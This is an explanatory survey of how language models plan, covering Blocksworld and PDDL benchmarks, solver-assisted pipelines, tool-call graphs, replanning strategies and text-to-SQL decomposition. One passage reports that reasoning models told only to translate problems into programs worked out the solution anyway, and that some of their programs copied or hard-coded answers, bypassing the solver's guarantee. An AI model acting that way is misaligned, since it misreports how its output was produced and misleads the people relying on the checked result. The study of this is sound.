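In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether language models could write valid plans for an especially easy kind of Blocksworld problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 problems without examples and 59.3% with worked examples of exactly this kind. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply on taller stacks, although the procedure is the same at any height. Stechly et al. concluded that the models were matching patterns and had not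 learned the procedure.

They also concluded that examples help only when they are very specific, but their figures support this less well. With examples of a method that works for every Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 still reached 51.3%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1%, up from 24.5% with the narrow examples. GPT-4 stayed near its starting point, at 6.9%, only when the prompt was general enough for any PDDL domain.

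### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati and colleagues still saw a role for language models in planning. They proposed a framework called LLM-Modulo, in which the model generates candidate plans and outside programs check whether they are correct.

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Translators, which can themselves be language models, convert the plan into the format that each critic needs.
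3. The critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness and must be sound, meaning that they never approve an invalid plan. VAL is one example. Soft critics judge matters such as style and can be language models.
4. If all the hard critics approve, the system returns the plan.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model revises its plan.

The feedback can vary in detail. For the six-step plan above, a critic could report only that the plan is wrong, or it could add that B is not clear at step 5, or suggest a different order. In every case, any plan the system returns is valid according to the critics' description of the world. The system may not return a plan at all, because the model may never propose a valid one.

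With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a package-delivery domain. On Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%. The extra attempts matter here as well as the feedback. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance, roughly GPT-4's score on Blocksworld with one attempt, then 15 attempts would succeed with probability

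1 − 0.65¹⁵ ≈ 99.8%.

The actual figure was much lower, so failures on the same problem must be correlated. The model could not solve some problems even when a reliable critic pointed out its errors.

### Frontier models against classical planners

Newer language models can plan by themselves, contrary to earlier claims. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the tasks in training. The new tasks were also much harder than usual. Blocksworld problems in PlanBench have at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

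Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second version of the test, random strings replaced all the names.

| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
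| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 took less than three years. Partway through that period, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) reported results on 93 older competition problems. The best models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4% of them, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two.

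Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the classical planner Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 44 tasks to the planner's 23 in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, and 45 to 30 in Spanner, which involves collecting tools and tightening nuts. In the other six domains combined, Scorpion Maidu solved more, 181 to 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do best where plans repeat a pattern of actions. A model that identifies the pattern can apply it to a very large task, whereas a general-purpose planner may have to search.

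A Google DeepMind experiment fits this explanation. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro retrieve blocks from many towers and build a new one. Gemini found shortest possible plans for some problems with over 100 target blocks, while the classical planners, limited to 60 seconds, struggled beyond about 25. No two targets shared a tower in these problems, so simply uncovering all the targets and then stacking them in order gives a shortest plan. When the researchers put two targets in each tower, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%.

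The results with random names are evidence against pure retrieval, at least for the strongest model. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were random, although it often needed many more reasoning tokens. Its reasoning shows that it recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in them. Weaker models rely much more on familiar words. When Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed everything in 40 Blocksworld problems, the number of valid plans from Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, fell from 27 to 16.

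Classical planners still have some advantages over language models. They often solve these tasks within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors. They can also guarantee a shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require.

### Whether a solver still helps

Alternatively, the model can translate the task into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical solver. Kambhampati and colleagues considered this too modest a role for a language model. Using a solver might also bring no benefit if the model already plans well.

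In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared several models with and without a program that writes PDDL files and runs a solver on them. The program uses error reports from the solver and a validator to choose a specialised prompt for repairing the files, up to four times. It then turns the plan back into ordinary language.

| Average success on four PlanBench domains (%) | Model alone | With PDDL and a solver |
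|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6 | 97.8 |

With a solver, GPT-5.4 rose from 33% to 100% on Mystery Blocksworld, while Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 without the solver scored far below the smaller and older GPT-5-mini, probably because the models ran with different settings, such as how much each reasoned before answering. If so, GPT-5.4's gain shows how much a solver helps a model that reasons little, and is weaker evidence of how much it would help GPT-5.4 at its best.

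The scoring was also less strict than VAL. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, and repeated judgements of the same results differed by up to 12 points. This variation is too small to explain GPT-5.4's gain, but it makes small differences in scores meaningless.

Translation can also hurt performance. On long Sokoban puzzles, in which an agent pushes boxes through a corridor, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 78% to 20% when it used the system. On scheduling problems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each did about as well with the system as without it.

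Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, investigated which part of such a system helps. They gave the model a task in plain language with the names of the actions, but left it to infer the preconditions and effects. They ran the final plans in a simulator that followed the true rules. On 106 problems, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% by planning directly. Two older translation methods, adapted by the researchers, solved 34.9% and 45.3%. PDDLCoder, an agent that can repeatedly edit its PDDL, run a solver and ask for criticism of the plan, solved 89.6%.

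Without its feedback tools, PDDLCoder fell to 64.2%, below direct planning, so the translation helped only when the agent could check and revise it. With those tools, PDDLCoder wrote over four times as many tokens as direct planning and read about 70 times as many. Laule and colleagues did not give the direct planner a similar budget, so part of the 15-point advantage may come from extra computation.

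A solver's guarantee can also be lost without anyone noticing. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to translate problems into programs without solving them. The models worked on the solution anyway in 85% of cases. Most of the programs still computed the answer from scratch, but about 9% copied some or all of it from the model's reasoning. Nineteen programs simply printed a wrong answer, which no solver could have corrected. Hiding the problem's values until the program ran eliminated nearly all of this behaviour without reducing accuracy.

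### Outside checks and incomplete descriptions

Plans still need an outside check, as the older position held. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks, so the probability *q* that one of its plans is right is about 68% on these tasks, and an invalid plan can look just like a valid one until a validator runs it. A verifier does not change *q* for a single attempt, but it can catch a wrong plan before anyone acts on it, so that the model can try again. Developers can use the same check in training. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes a system that learns from a solver's feedback on the PDDL it writes.

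PDDLCoder's results count against the claim that models cannot usefully criticise plans. Its critic is a language model that compares the plan with the plain-language task, and removing it reduced the number of solved problems from 95 to 73. But the critic is not sound in the LLM-Modulo sense, since nine plans still reached the simulator and failed there.

The solver had found each of those nine plans valid under the PDDL that the model had written, but that PDDL did not match the real task. In one domain, for example, models often left out the rule that a robot cannot take a ring from underneath another ring. A validator that uses the same PDDL cannot catch plans that break the missing rule.

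*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) separates the difficulty of interpreting a request from that of solving the resulting formal problem. The competition tasks test only the solving, because the model receives every rule and relevant fact. Even benchmarks that start from plain language may understate how hard requests are to interpret. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, point out that the descriptions in these benchmarks often correspond to the PDDL piece by piece, unlike real requests.

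Databases and codebases rarely come with such a description. In the rename from `get_price` to `unit_price`, a complete list of effects would have included the fact that changing the definition breaks `report.py`. Anyone who could write that list would already know which files to edit. A request for "active customers" may leave unclear whether to count someone who has an account but has bought nothing for a year. A compiler or a test suite can catch some of the resulting mistakes, but the agent cannot learn from either what the user meant. A high score on PDDL tasks is therefore good evidence that a model can order actions whose consequences are given. In a repository or a database, the agent first has to find out many of those consequences, usually through tool calls.

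## How a planner turns a task into tool calls

To work on a database or a repository, a planner must turn its plan into tool calls. It decides which tools to call, what to pass to each one and which calls must wait for others. It also needs a rule for when to revise the plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all of these decisions with the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees.

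### From a question to a graph of calls

The planner first reads the tool definitions, which list each tool's name, purpose and arguments. In one of the tool sets that Otani and colleagues used, Find looks up an entity by name, Relate follows a relation from one entity to another, and SelectBetween picks the one of two entities with the higher or lower value of an attribute. These three tools are enough for this question. The planner can find Google with one lookup. The question doesn't name Instagram's parent company, so the planner has to look up Instagram and then follow the right relation to the parent company.

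| Step | Tool | Arguments | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find | "Google" | – |
| 2 | Find | "Instagram" | – |
| 3 | Relate | $2, "parent company" | 2 |
| 4 | SelectBetween | $1, $3, "employees", higher | 1 and 3 |

The planner can fill in "Google" immediately because the name is in the question. The parent company isn't known yet, so the planner writes the placeholder $3, which stands for whatever step 3 returns. *ReWOO* (2023) describes an early planner that used such placeholders, and the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a starting point for systems that plan first and execute afterwards. The format in *OrchDAG* (2025) is close to the table above. Each call is a record with an identifier, a tool name, the arguments and a list of the calls it depends on.

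The last column is needed because the placeholders show only which step uses which result, and a call can depend on another without using its output. In the rename from `get_price` to `unit_price`, the test run uses no output from the edits but must run after them. The planner in *HyperAgent* (2026) therefore records dependencies on effects as well as on data. It also uses a map that links two tools when the output of one fits an input of the other.

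The calls and their dependencies form a graph without loops. Otani and colleagues describe its shape by its depth and breadth. Depth, *d*, is the number of calls in the longest chain, which here is 2 → 3 → 4, so *d* = 3. Breadth is the number of calls divided by the depth, *b* = |*V*| / *d* = 4/3. If every call takes one second, making them one after another takes four seconds, but running steps 1 and 2 at the same time reduces this to three.

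An ordinary program can schedule the calls without a language model. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMCompiler, a system in which such a program starts each call as soon as the calls it depends on have finished, and replaces the placeholders with those calls' results. The first calls can start while the model is still writing the rest of the plan. Compared with ReAct, LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times as fast and cut costs by a factor of up to 6.7.

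The planner also has to choose how large to make each step. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a step that writes a whole report and so has to wait for every result. Splitting it into one step for the findings and another for the test summary could let each start earlier, but would make the graph larger. The same paper points out that retries need care when a call has side effects. An agent can safely repeat a search, but if it repeats a payment, the customer may pay twice. One remedy is to give each request a unique ID so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat.

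### One history, read at different times

Otani and colleagues write the two styles of planning as policies. Let *q* be the question, *a*ᵢ the *i*-th call and *o*ᵢ its result. A step-by-step agent samples one call at a time:

*a*ₜ ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁).

A full-plan-first agent samples all *n* calls from the question alone:

(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ~ π(*q*).

If call *k* fails, the agent samples a new plan *P*′ for the rest of the task:

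*P*′ ~ π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ).

For *t* = *k* + 1, the first and third formulas condition on the same history. The step-by-step agent reads this history after every call and writes the next call, while the full-plan-first agent reads it only after a failure and then writes all the remaining calls.

Suppose step 3 looks up "parent company", but the knowledge base stores that relation as "owned by". The lookup fails, and the tool returns an error with a list of similar names.

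| Moment | Step by step | Full plan first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The model writes step 1. | The model writes steps 1 to 4. |
| Step 1 succeeds | The model writes step 2. | The program continues. |
| Step 2 succeeds | The model writes step 3. | The program continues. |
| Step 3 fails | The model writes a lookup of "owned by". | The model writes a lookup of "owned by" and a new comparison. |
| The new lookup succeeds | The model writes the comparison. | The program continues. |
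| Times the model runs | 5 | 2 |

In both columns, the model has the question, the entries for Google and Instagram, and the error message when it writes the corrected lookup. The full-plan-first agent keeps the results of steps 1 and 2 and adds its new steps after the failed one. It has to rewrite the comparison because the old version refers to $3, which never received a value.

The step-by-step agent uses more tokens mainly because the model processes the tool definitions and solved examples again on every run. If these take up 5,000 tokens, the step-by-step agent processes 25,000 tokens of fixed text over five runs, and the other agent processes 10,000 over two. Some step-by-step agents can issue independent calls together, which would save one run here.

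### A controlled comparison

Otani and colleagues tested whether the extra monitoring improves accuracy by comparing two agents with the same model, tools and ten solved examples similar to the question. Each agent could make up to 30 calls and retry up to eight times after failures. The full-plan-first agent replanned only when a call returned an error or no result.

The researchers used 929 questions from KQA Pro, which come with 27 tools for querying part of the knowledge base Wikidata, and 1,115 from GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ, which share seven tools for querying another knowledge base, Freebase. They also built 1,000 tasks from HotpotQA, each with one to five questions for the agent to answer using a search tool and a reasoning tool. They ran every task three times, and a language model judged the answers.

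| Accuracy (%), full plan / step by step | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
| HotpotQA tasks | 57.2 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

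In 17 of the 20 comparisons, full-plan and step-by-step planning are within four points of each other. The exceptions are Gemini 3 Flash on GrailQA and GraphQ, where the full plan is ahead by 15 and 17 points, and Qwen3 on the HotpotQA tasks, where it is behind by 10. Otani and colleagues conclude that there is no statistical evidence that step-by-step planning is better, which is a fair summary of the average but too strong for individual models. In their regression, which adjusts for question difficulty, step-by-step planning is significantly better in three of the 12 combinations of model and task type and significantly worse in three others.

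The savings in input tokens are more consistent. The full-plan-first agent used fewer input tokens in all 20 comparisons, usually by a factor of two to three. The factor reached 4.7 on KQA Pro, which has the longest tool definitions, and was below two on the HotpotQA tasks, which have only two tools. The full-plan-first agent produced more output tokens with every model except GPT-5 mini, because it writes a whole plan and rewrites the remainder after each failure. The extra output was at most about a tenth of the input saved. Many providers charge less for input that repeats from one run to the next, though, so the saving in money may be smaller than the saving in tokens.

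The regression gives little evidence that step-by-step planning gains an advantage over a full plan as questions get more complicated. Deeper and broader graphs were harder for both styles. For GPT-4.1 mini on KQA Pro, one standard deviation of extra depth cut the odds of a right answer by almost half with a full plan and by almost 60% with step-by-step planning. Of the regression's 24 estimates of whether depth or breadth affects the two styles differently, 17 are not significant, and six of the other seven favor the full plan.

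In the main tests, if the planner asked for `employees` and the knowledge base had only `employee_counts`, the tool searched for similar names and a language model chose among them. The researchers also ran tests without this help, and with one search result instead of ten on HotpotQA. Accuracy usually fell by similar amounts whether the planner worked step by step or from a full plan. Gemini 3 Flash was again an exception, losing 19 points on the HotpotQA tasks when it worked step by step and 6.5 with a full plan.

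Gemini did worse when planning step by step, partly because it got stuck repeating searches. In one task it had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer, but the search tool returned only a page about Richard Schlesinger. The step-by-step agent rephrased its question twice and then sent the same query again. When the search tool returned one result per query, the step-by-step agent repeated an identical call in 66.9% of the HotpotQA tasks, compared with 13.9% for the agent that planned every step first.

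Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a complete new plan pushes the model to rethink its strategy. A simpler explanation for some of Gemini's advantage with full plans may be a sentence in their replanning prompt that explicitly forbids repeating a step that has already run. The step-by-step agent's prompt has no such sentence, although the search tool's error message does suggest trying a different question.

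### Tasks that need exploration

The questions in this study suit advance planning. The researchers kept only knowledge-base questions for which a reference program ran and returned the right answer, and they removed HotpotQA questions in which a step might yield several candidates. The ten solved examples also showed the model how to combine the same tools for similar questions, so it rarely had to invent the structure of a plan. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step planning may still be better when the agent has to explore.

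When a web-browsing agent is asked to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, a planner that hasn't opened the page can only write "identify the top contributor and follow them". Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plan-and-Act* that an executor with a fixed plan may keep following it even after a search returns nothing. Their planner therefore writes a new plan after every action, and it adds the contributor's name once the name appears on the page. This combines a full plan with constant monitoring, but it runs the model more often than replanning only after a failure would.

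Sometimes the agent doesn't know which tools exist. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and the agent sees only the tools it finds by searching. The shortest solutions take five to nine calls, and each call may return a value that the agent needs before it can use the next tool. A planner can't write out these calls at the start because it doesn't yet know the tools' names.

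The agents in this test chose one action at a time, and many did badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% of the tasks correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 52%. When the researchers disabled tools so that only the longest route to the answer remained, GPT-5.4 fell to 11%. In its failed runs it typically made some progress, took a step that led nowhere and never made progress again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward before 78% of such steps, but it tended to pick one from its latest searches instead.

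So an agent that has to explore can't make a complete plan at the start, but reading every result doesn't keep it on task either. Extending a plan as it discovers tools might help it keep track of the useful ones, but this is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not compare planning styles.

### Results that are wrong but look right

Step 1 might succeed but return a small foreign subsidiary of Google. The subsidiary also has an employee count, so the comparison runs normally and may name the wrong company. The full-plan-first agent never replans, because no call has failed. A database query with a mistaken condition can go wrong in the same way.

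The tests with less forgiving tools don't cover results that are plausible but wrong. They made the tools return empty results more often, which triggers replanning. A step-by-step agent may handle plausible but wrong results better, because the model reads each result before it continues.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents use that opportunity. He ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and inserted one fault into each run. Some faults produced an explicit error. Others changed a result's content but kept its format, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of runs, and did the same for altered results in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked, so the 58.8% probably includes some false alarms.

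The reasoning models in this experiment noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts (by 9.3 points) but changed their next action more often. Kraishan also told two models from one family to check every result, which made no clear difference. He counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Even so, step-by-step monitoring seems a weak defence against results of this kind.

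Some systems, such as *ReWOO*, check results only at the end. A final model reads the plan and all the results before it answers, and prompting it to use them "with caution" improved performance. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) moves the check into the harness, which tests every result for consistency and re-checks any failure once, without an extra model call. In the Google example, a program could check that the returned entity matches the planner's request. The planner could treat a failed check as an error and replan, which would keep most of the savings of a full plan, but this works only for properties that someone has thought to check.

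### Splitting a subtask after the executor fails

A planner can also wait to see whether the task needs a plan, as in *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023).

1. The executor attempts the whole task step by step and reports "task completed" or "task failed".
2. If it reports failure, the planner splits the task into roughly three to five subtasks and joins them with AND or OR. AND means that all must succeed in order, and OR means that one is enough.
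3. The system applies the same procedure to each subtask, up to a maximum depth.

If the executor fails to put a clean mug on a desk, for instance, the planner might make "find a mug" the first subtask. If the executor fails at that too, the planner splits it into "find a mug on the countertop" OR "find a mug in the cabinet". The planner revises only the part that failed, whereas the full-plan-first agent of Otani and colleagues rewrites the whole remaining plan.

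Prasad and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld, the household game; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and TextCraft, in which the agent crafts Minecraft items from their ingredients.

| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step (ReAct) | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Step by step, repeated attempts | 47.8 | 30 | 15 |
| Fixed plan, no replanning | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
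| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The repeated attempts used about as many model calls as ADaPT, so more tries alone do not explain the gain. The fixed plan did no better than ReAct on ALFWorld and much worse on WebShop, probably because it had no way to recover when the executor could not complete a subtask. Otani and colleagues suspect that full plans are considered brittle largely because of comparisons like this one.

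ADaPT also planned more when the task was harder. In TextCraft, where one level means that the executor needed no plan, successful runs used an average of 1.9 levels for recipes with two levels and 2.8 for recipes with three. A current model would complete many of these tasks on the first attempt, so it would seldom need the planner. ADaPT relies on the executor to report whether it succeeded. Prasad and colleagues found that these reports closely matched the real outcomes in these games, but if the executor wrongly reports success, ADaPT doesn't break the task down.

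### Training a planner by how much its plans help

The planners so far are mostly general models that follow a prompt. Training one requires a way to score its plans. Task completion alone is an unreliable score, because a strong executor may succeed despite a bad plan. EAGLET, the method in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by running the executor twice, with and without the plan.

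If the executor does better with the plan, the plan earns

(1 + α)^(*m*₀ − *m*₁),

where *m*₀ is the number of steps without the plan, *m*₁ is the number with it, and α is 0.2. Otherwise it earns nothing. Suppose the executor fails after 15 steps on its own and succeeds in 12 with the plan. The reward is then 1.2³ ≈ 1.73. If it succeeds both times, the reward is zero, even if the plan saved steps. In a game that scores only success or failure, the planner therefore learns from tasks that the executor cannot yet do alone.

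Si and colleagues add up this reward for two executors, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a version of the same model with extra training on the tasks, so a plan gets the most reward when it helps both. They first train the planner, another copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, on plans that a larger model writes based on successful runs, discarding any plan that makes either executor do worse. They then train the planner with the reward.

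After training, the planner writes one plan from the task description, and the executor receives it as part of its instructions. The executor still works step by step and can depart from the plan, unlike executors that enforce a plan's structure. The scores below are averages over ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a game of simulated science experiments.

| Executor | Without a plan | With an EAGLET plan |
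|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with task training | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 |

With the planner's plans, GPT-5 also needed fewer steps on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4. GPT-5 was the executor in both cases, and the planner, with 8 billion parameters, is hardly a stronger model. But the planner was trained on these environments and GPT-5 presumably was not. The plans may therefore contain facts about the games as well as a good order of steps, and the scores do not separate the effects of the two.

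On ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 without a plan, 79.5 with a plan it wrote itself, and 84.0 with EAGLET's plan. Slightly less than half of the gain therefore came from having a plan, and the rest came from using a planner that had learned which plans help. Stronger executors gained less, from 20 points for the untrained Llama to fewer than four for GPT-5, which had less room to improve.

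## How SQL planners turn a question into a query

Relational databases store data in tables, and SQL is the standard language for querying them. A text-to-SQL system takes a question in ordinary language and the database's schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. The system writes a query, the database runs it, and the result answers the question. A plan for this task mostly specifies which tables the query reads, which intermediate results it computes and how it combines them.

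Suppose a shop manager asks which region has the highest average spend per customer, among customers with at least three orders. The database has a `customers` table with each customer's ID and region, and an `orders` table with one row per order, giving the customer's ID and the amount.

| Customer | Region | Orders | Total spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 3 of 20 each | 60 |
| B | North | 3 of 20 each | 60 |
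| C | South | 10 of 10 each | 100 |

"Per customer" means that the average runs over customers' totals. It is 60 in the North and 100 in the South, so the answer is South. This query finds it:

```sql
WITH totals AS (
  SELECT customer_id, SUM(amount) AS total
  FROM orders
  GROUP BY customer_id
  HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3
)
SELECT c.region
FROM totals AS t JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = t.customer_id
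GROUP BY c.region
ORDER BY AVG(t.total) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The part in brackets is a common table expression, an intermediate result with a name that the rest of the query can use like a table. It adds up each customer's orders and drops customers with fewer than three. The remaining lines look up the regions and average the totals. The next query looks similar but gives the wrong answer:

```sql
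SELECT c.region
FROM orders AS o JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.customer_id IN (
  SELECT customer_id FROM orders
  GROUP BY customer_id HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3
)
GROUP BY c.region
ORDER BY AVG(o.amount) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query averages over orders instead of customers, which gives 20 for the North and 10 for the South, so it returns North, and the database reports no error.

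A sensible decomposition can still lead to this query. A planner might ask which customers have at least three orders, which orders those customers placed, and which region each customer belongs to. Each subquestion is valid, and a model can answer all three correctly. It makes the mistake when it combines the answers, by averaging before it adds up each customer's orders.

*Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error in queries about a database of American bridges, although human reviewers judged 96.9% of the subquestions valid. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's rank by average bridge age. The system selected the 15 states first and then ranked them only against one another instead of against all the states.

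### What makes the task hard

A model can read the shop's whole schema at once, but the largest databases in Spider 2.0, a benchmark based on business databases, have between 60,000 and 72,000 columns, according to *FlexSQL* (Pham, He and colleagues, 2026). Schema linking means matching the words in a question to tables and columns. *DIN-SQL* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) examined an early OpenAI model's failures on a sample of 500 questions and found that schema linking errors were the largest category. For a question about the average capacity of stadiums, the model used a column named "average" instead of calculating the average.

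A SQL query needs the right values as well as the right columns. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing text-to-SQL systems, all using Claude Opus 4.5, on financial databases. These databases store terms such as "quarterly" and "revenue" as numeric codes, which other tables define, and a typical query joins about six tables. Over 99% of the queries ran, but no system answered more than half of the questions correctly, mostly because the queries filtered on the wrong codes.

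Joins, which match rows from different tables, can also cause errors. If a join matches one customer to several rows, a later sum may count that customer's spending several times. Queries can also be deeply nested. *BEAVER* (2024) gives an example from a university database whose reference query runs to more than 100 lines, and recommends writing such queries as separate common table expressions and then joining them. SQL also behaves differently across dialects. In SQLite, a small database engine, dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder, so 1 divided by 5 gives 0 unless the query first converts a number to a decimal.

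People who read the query may not notice a mistake. *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) reports a user study in which, about 66% of the time, software engineers who were not SQL experts failed to tell whether a complex query matched its question. Execution accuracy can also miss mistakes. For example, the shop query would still return South without the three-order condition.

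### DIN-SQL's fixed stages

DIN-SQL (2023) sends a language model a series of prompts in a fixed order. It ran on GPT-4 and Codex, which was then the name of an OpenAI model for code.

1. Schema linking. The model matches "region" to `customers.region` and "spend" to `orders.amount`, and picks out the value 3.
2. Classification and decomposition. It labels a question easy if one table is enough, non-nested if the query needs a join but no subquery, and nested if it needs a subquery or a set operation. It also lists the tables to join and, for a nested question, the subquestions.
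3. Generation. Each class has its own prompt. For a nested question, the model writes SQL for the subquestions, then an intermediate form between English and SQL, and then the final query.
4. Self-correction. The model checks its query for mistakes without running it.

The regional question should count as nested, with a subquestion about the total spend of each customer who has at least three orders. If the model identifies only the join and labels the question non-nested, it gets no subquestion and may well average the individual orders instead of the customer totals. The intermediate form does little to prevent this error because it omits the `GROUP BY` clause, so the model still has to determine what to group, and in what order, when it writes the final SQL.

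Pourreza and Rafiei tested whether the classification improved accuracy, using the largest Codex model and the development questions of Spider, an older benchmark with fairly small databases. The full system answered 69.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.1% when every question got the simplest prompt and 68.2% when every question got the most decomposed one. On the hardest questions, the decomposed prompt scored 38.6% and the simple one 27.1%, but on the easiest the simple prompt did better, with 87.9% to 84.2%. The decomposed prompt also added the intermediate form, so decomposition may not account for all of the gain on hard questions.

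The effect of the self-correction stage depended on the prompt's wording. Accuracy was 73.3% without correction. It fell to 70.0% with GPT-4 instructed to treat its query as buggy, and rose to 74.2% with a milder instruction to check for possible problems.

### CHASE-SQL's competing queries

DIN-SQL relies on a single decomposition. *CHASE-SQL* (Pourreza, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system built at Google, writes many candidate queries in different ways and then chooses between them.

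In one approach, divide and conquer, the model starts with a query in which plain English stands in for the difficult part, such as `SELECT region FROM customers WHERE` followed by "region has the highest average spend per customer". It breaks that phrase into smaller ones until it can write each in SQL, assembles the query from the innermost part outward, and then simplifies it. The worked example in the prompt safely merges several nested queries into a single join, but in the region query, a careless merge could remove the step that adds up each customer's orders and so produce the wrong average.

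Another way is to imitate a query plan, the list of operations a database engine works out before it runs a query. The prompt contains examples of these plans in plain English, and the model writes one for the new question before writing any SQL. For the regional question, the plan might read the orders, group them by customer, add up each group, drop groups with fewer than three orders, look up the regions and average the totals. This helps because each operation makes clear whether a row stands for an order, a customer or a region. However, no database engine has produced or checked the plan, because the query does not exist yet.

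A third generator does not plan. It writes dozens of sample questions and queries about the same database and uses them as examples.

Each generator produces seven candidates. If a query fails or returns nothing, the model tries up to three times to fix it. CHASE-SQL then compares every candidate with every other one, in both orders. If two candidates return the same result, the one listed first gets a point. If the results differ, a smaller model trained for this purpose reads the question, the two queries and their results, and awards the point to the query it judges correct. CHASE-SQL selects the candidate with the most points.

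Suppose there are only five candidates, and three return North while two return South. A majority vote would choose North. If the selection model always prefers South, each South query gets six points against the North queries and one point from the other South query, for a total of seven. Each North query gets two points. More generally, let *n* be the number of candidates, split between two answers, and let *p* be the share of mixed comparisons that South wins. The average score of the South queries minus that of the North queries is then

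*n*(2*p* − 1).

The sizes of the two groups cancel out, so South comes out ahead on average whenever *p* is above one half, no matter how few candidates support it. This helps only if the selection model is good. When it compared a right query with a wrong one, it chose the right one 71% of the time.

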